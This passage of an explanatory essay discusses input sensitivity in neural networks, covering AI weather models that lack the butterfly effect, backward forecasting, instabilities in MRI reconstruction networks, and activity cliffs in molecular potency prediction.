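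Numerical noise probably doesn't explain the faster growth. Hassanzadeh and colleagues used higher-precision arithmetic and checked that identical initial states gave identical forecasts. But they don't claim to have found the real butterfly effect. The growth did not always coincide with rain, and at the smallest scales the forecasts drifted further apart than is physically possible. The networks with short steps can also become unstable near the poles when run this way, so the main results exclude those regions.

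The drop from 9.3 to 2.0 days has a second possible cause. The 24-hour network needs about 9 steps for a 9-day forecast, while the 1-hour network needs 48 for a 2-day forecast, and each step adds an error. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of how fast they grow.

### An artificial atmosphere with nothing left out

For a cleaner test, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Edward Lorenz devised as a simple model of the atmosphere. Eight slow variables represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast variables represent small-scale processes. The equations are known, so the training data can include everything.

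They trained 12 networks with the same design and squared-error loss. Half predicted the future and half the past. Some received only the slow variables, while others received all 264. The time step was 1, 5 or 10 times the step used to solve the equations. Each network learned from 9 million examples.

The forecasting network with the least complete data, which had only the slow variables at the longest step, behaved like Pangu-Weather with a 24-hour step. It forecast well, and small differences grew slowly. The network with complete data reproduced the fast growth of the true equations, but its error after 4.5 days was about seven times as large.

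Hassanzadeh and colleagues also measured how fast very small differences in the slow variables grow. The table gives their average rates as doubling times, using the convention that one Lorenz 96 time unit corresponds to about five days of weather.

| System | Growth rate per time unit | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| True equations | 21.9 | 4 hours |
| Network with all variables, shortest step | 26.8 | 3 hours |
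| Network with slow variables only, shortest step | 3.05 | 27 hours |
| Network with slow variables only, longest step | 2.81 | 30 hours |

The last two networks have almost the same growth rate even though one takes ten times as many steps as the other, so the slow growth comes mainly from the missing variables rather than the step length. The estimates vary a good deal between starting points, but much less than the gap between about 3 and more than 20.

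The network closest to the true equations forecasts worst because every network makes small errors, and in this one they grow fastest. An error of 0.001 needs about ten doublings to reach 1. This takes little more than a day if errors double every 3 hours, and more than 12 days if they double every 30 hours. The real difference is smaller, because errors grow more slowly once they are large, and the network with missing variables starts with larger errors. The true equations add almost no error, so they avoid this problem when they start from the exact state.

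Slow growth of tiny differences is therefore a fault in a model that should describe how those differences develop, but an advantage in one that has to forecast large weather systems from imperfect data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make much the same point and ask whether AI forecasts should become more like physics if that makes them less accurate.

The accurate models are still sensitive to their inputs. Small differences grow exponentially in them, as in ordinary chaos, but the growth rate does not increase as the differences get smaller.

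### Is averaging to blame?

Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the idea that training towards an average is the main cause. First, all 12 Lorenz networks used the same squared-error loss, yet those with complete or nearly complete data had rapid error growth. Second, diffusion models also lack the butterfly effect, even though they generate one possible future at a time instead of an average. This was true of GenCast and of a diffusion model the team trained on data from a simplified climate model.

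The first argument shows that a squared-error loss isn't enough to cause the effect. But it relies on complete data from exact equations, where only one future is possible and there is nothing to average. Averaging could still contribute when variables are missing, because many futures are then possible. The second argument is stronger because it removes the averaging and keeps the incomplete data.

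They also question whether errors in the estimated weather states are responsible. Networks trained on incomplete records of Lorenz 96 and their simplified climate model still lack the effect, even though the recorded states of these simulations contain no measurement errors. The problem can therefore arise without measurement errors, though they may add to it in real weather data.

Both explanations imply that a different network or loss function won't restore the butterfly effect if the training data doesn't contain it.

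### Models that return many forecasts

Some newer models add random noise inside the network to produce a set of forecasts from one initial state. Their developers train them so that the spread between the forecasts matches the real uncertainty. The spread could in principle show that the future is uncertain even if the model responds too weakly to a tiny input change.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (September 2026) compared four of these models (FourCastNet 3, GenCast, AIFS-ENS and a version of NeuralGCM) with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each. In all four models, the largest differences moved from small to large scales over time, as they should. After the first 12 hours, the spread in patterns 4,000 kilometres across and larger grew in every model much as it did in the physics-based ensemble.

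Chen and colleagues conclude that AI models poorly reproduce the fast early growth at small scales, but their evidence comes mainly from NeuralGCM. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, its forecasts began with less than a tenth of the expected spread, measured as variance, and didn't catch up. The other three models began with about as much spread as the physics-based ensemble, where the differences had already reached their maximum. Their spread stayed level, as expected, so the results don't show how they would respond to a much smaller difference.

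The study also used a single starting date, the same day in June 2021 as Selz and Craig. It relied on the models' own noise instead of tiny changes to the initial state, so it measures whether the spread is realistic rather than local input stability. For a model that returns many forecasts, realistic spread is arguably more useful, since a forecaster needs to know how uncertain the weather is, whatever the cause.

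### Working backwards

The other half of the Lorenz networks predicted the past. Hassanzadeh and colleagues did the same with real weather data, and their network was useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future.

Calculating past temperatures in the atmosphere from current ones should be almost impossible, because many atmospheric processes smooth out differences, and running them backwards magnifies the differences again. Suppose that heat conduction reduces a ripple in temperature to a thousandth of its height in one hour. Calculating backwards then means multiplying the ripple by 1,000. A ripple half as long fades to a trillionth of its height in the same hour, because the exponent grows with the square of the number of ripples per metre. At that length, an error of a trillionth of a degree in the current temperature becomes an error of a whole degree in the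 temperature an hour ago.

The network avoids this because its training data leaves out the finest ripples and contains only states that really occurred. It returns the earlier state that best fits the present one, based on the examples it has learned from, instead of reversing the equations. With the complete data from Lorenz 96, the networks' predictions of the past did blow up, much as the reversed equations do.

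Mathematicians call a problem ill-posed if tiny changes in the data can change the solution enormously. The usual remedy is to give up the details that the data can't determine, which makes the answer more stable and less sharp.

### Details the scanner didn't measure

Medical imaging has the same difficulty. A magnetic resonance scanner records measurements, and a program calculates an image from them. To save time, the scanner often records fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so many different images fit the same measurements. A neural network can choose among them by learning what real scans look like.

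Suppose an image has only two pixels, a and b, and the scanner measures a + b and 0.01(a − b). The images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are about 1.41 apart, but their measurements, (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01), are only 0.02 apart. A network that reconstructs both images to within 0.1 must change its output by at least 1.21 between these measurements, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 60, and noise of size 0.02 can make it reconstruct one image as the other.

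Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020) proved a general version of this in *The troublesome kernel*. The kernel is the set of image changes that leave the measurements exactly the same. If two images differ almost entirely by such a change, their measurements are almost the same, so a network that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable. Any network that is more accurate than the measurements support is therefore unstable, however it is designed. It may also add a detail that isn't there, because an image with the detail and one without it give almost the same measurements.

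In *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (preprint 2019, journal version 2020), Antun, Renna and colleagues had found such failures in practice. They searched for small changes that would do the most damage to medical imaging networks, much as Szegedy and colleagues had done for classifiers. Changes that were hard to see severely distorted the reconstructed images. Some networks also blurred or lost small structures that a doctor would need to see, and some produced worse images when given more measurements.

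Genzel, Macdonald and März replied later in 2020, in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, that instability is not typical of such networks. They attacked several standard designs and found them about as robust as total-variation minimisation, an older method that favours images with few abrupt changes and has proven stability guarantees. The networks had no special defences, but their training measurements included random noise, and Genzel and colleagues warn against training without it.

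The two-pixel scanner suggests how both sides can be right. Suppose (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common and the only possible images. If the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.002, the measurements (1, 0.01) almost certainly come from (1, 0), and the best network returns that image. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the same measurements come from (1, 0) with only 62% probability, and the output with the lowest average squared error is (0.62, 0.38), a blurred mixture. A network trained with this noise is much more stable, but it no longer reconstructs both images accurately. Gottschling and colleagues proved that such accuracy makes a network unstable, so their theorem doesn't apply to this one.

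Neither result is enough to determine which network a hospital should use, because the theorem doesn't establish how often real scans come in such pairs, and the experiments cover only particular networks, attacks and kinds of scan.

### Nearly the same molecule

In weather forecasting and medical imaging, stability can be justified because the input is an inaccurate or incomplete record. It is harder to justify when the input is exact, as it can be in drug discovery.

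Chemists use regression models to predict how strongly a molecule acts on a target in the body, such as a protein involved in a disease. Similar molecules usually have similar effects, but replacing a few atoms sometimes makes a molecule a hundred times as potent. Chemists call a pair of similar molecules with such different potencies an activity cliff.

Potency is usually given on a logarithmic scale, where a tenfold difference counts as 1 unit. If two nearly identical molecules differ a hundredfold in potency, their correct outputs are 2 units apart. A model that gives both the same value is wrong by at least 1 unit, or a factor of 10, for one of them. A model that is accurate to within 0.3 units for both must return outputs at least 1.4 units apart, so a stability test that allows only a smaller difference would reject it.

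Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022) tested 24 methods on 30 such targets in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*. They counted two molecules with very similar structures as a cliff if their potency differed at least tenfold. All the methods had difficulty with these molecules. Simpler methods based on chemical features chosen by experts did better than more complex deep networks, so a more flexible model doesn't necessarily learn where the cliffs are.

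A model that predicts similar potencies for two molecules on either side of a cliff makes the same kind of mistake as the digit classifiers that kept their answer after an edit had changed the digit. Neither molecule is a corrupted reading of the other, so the model has no reason to average their potencies. However, measured potencies contain errors, and a model should ignore a cliff that rests on a single bad measurement. Repeating the measurement would show whether the cliff is real, which a stability test can't do.

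The size of a cliff also depends on how similarity is measured. Two molecules may share almost all their atoms but differ where they bind to the protein. A distance measure that gave more weight to that part of the molecule would put them far apart, so the correct output would no longer change sharply over a small distance. As with images, finding such a measure would be much of the model's task.
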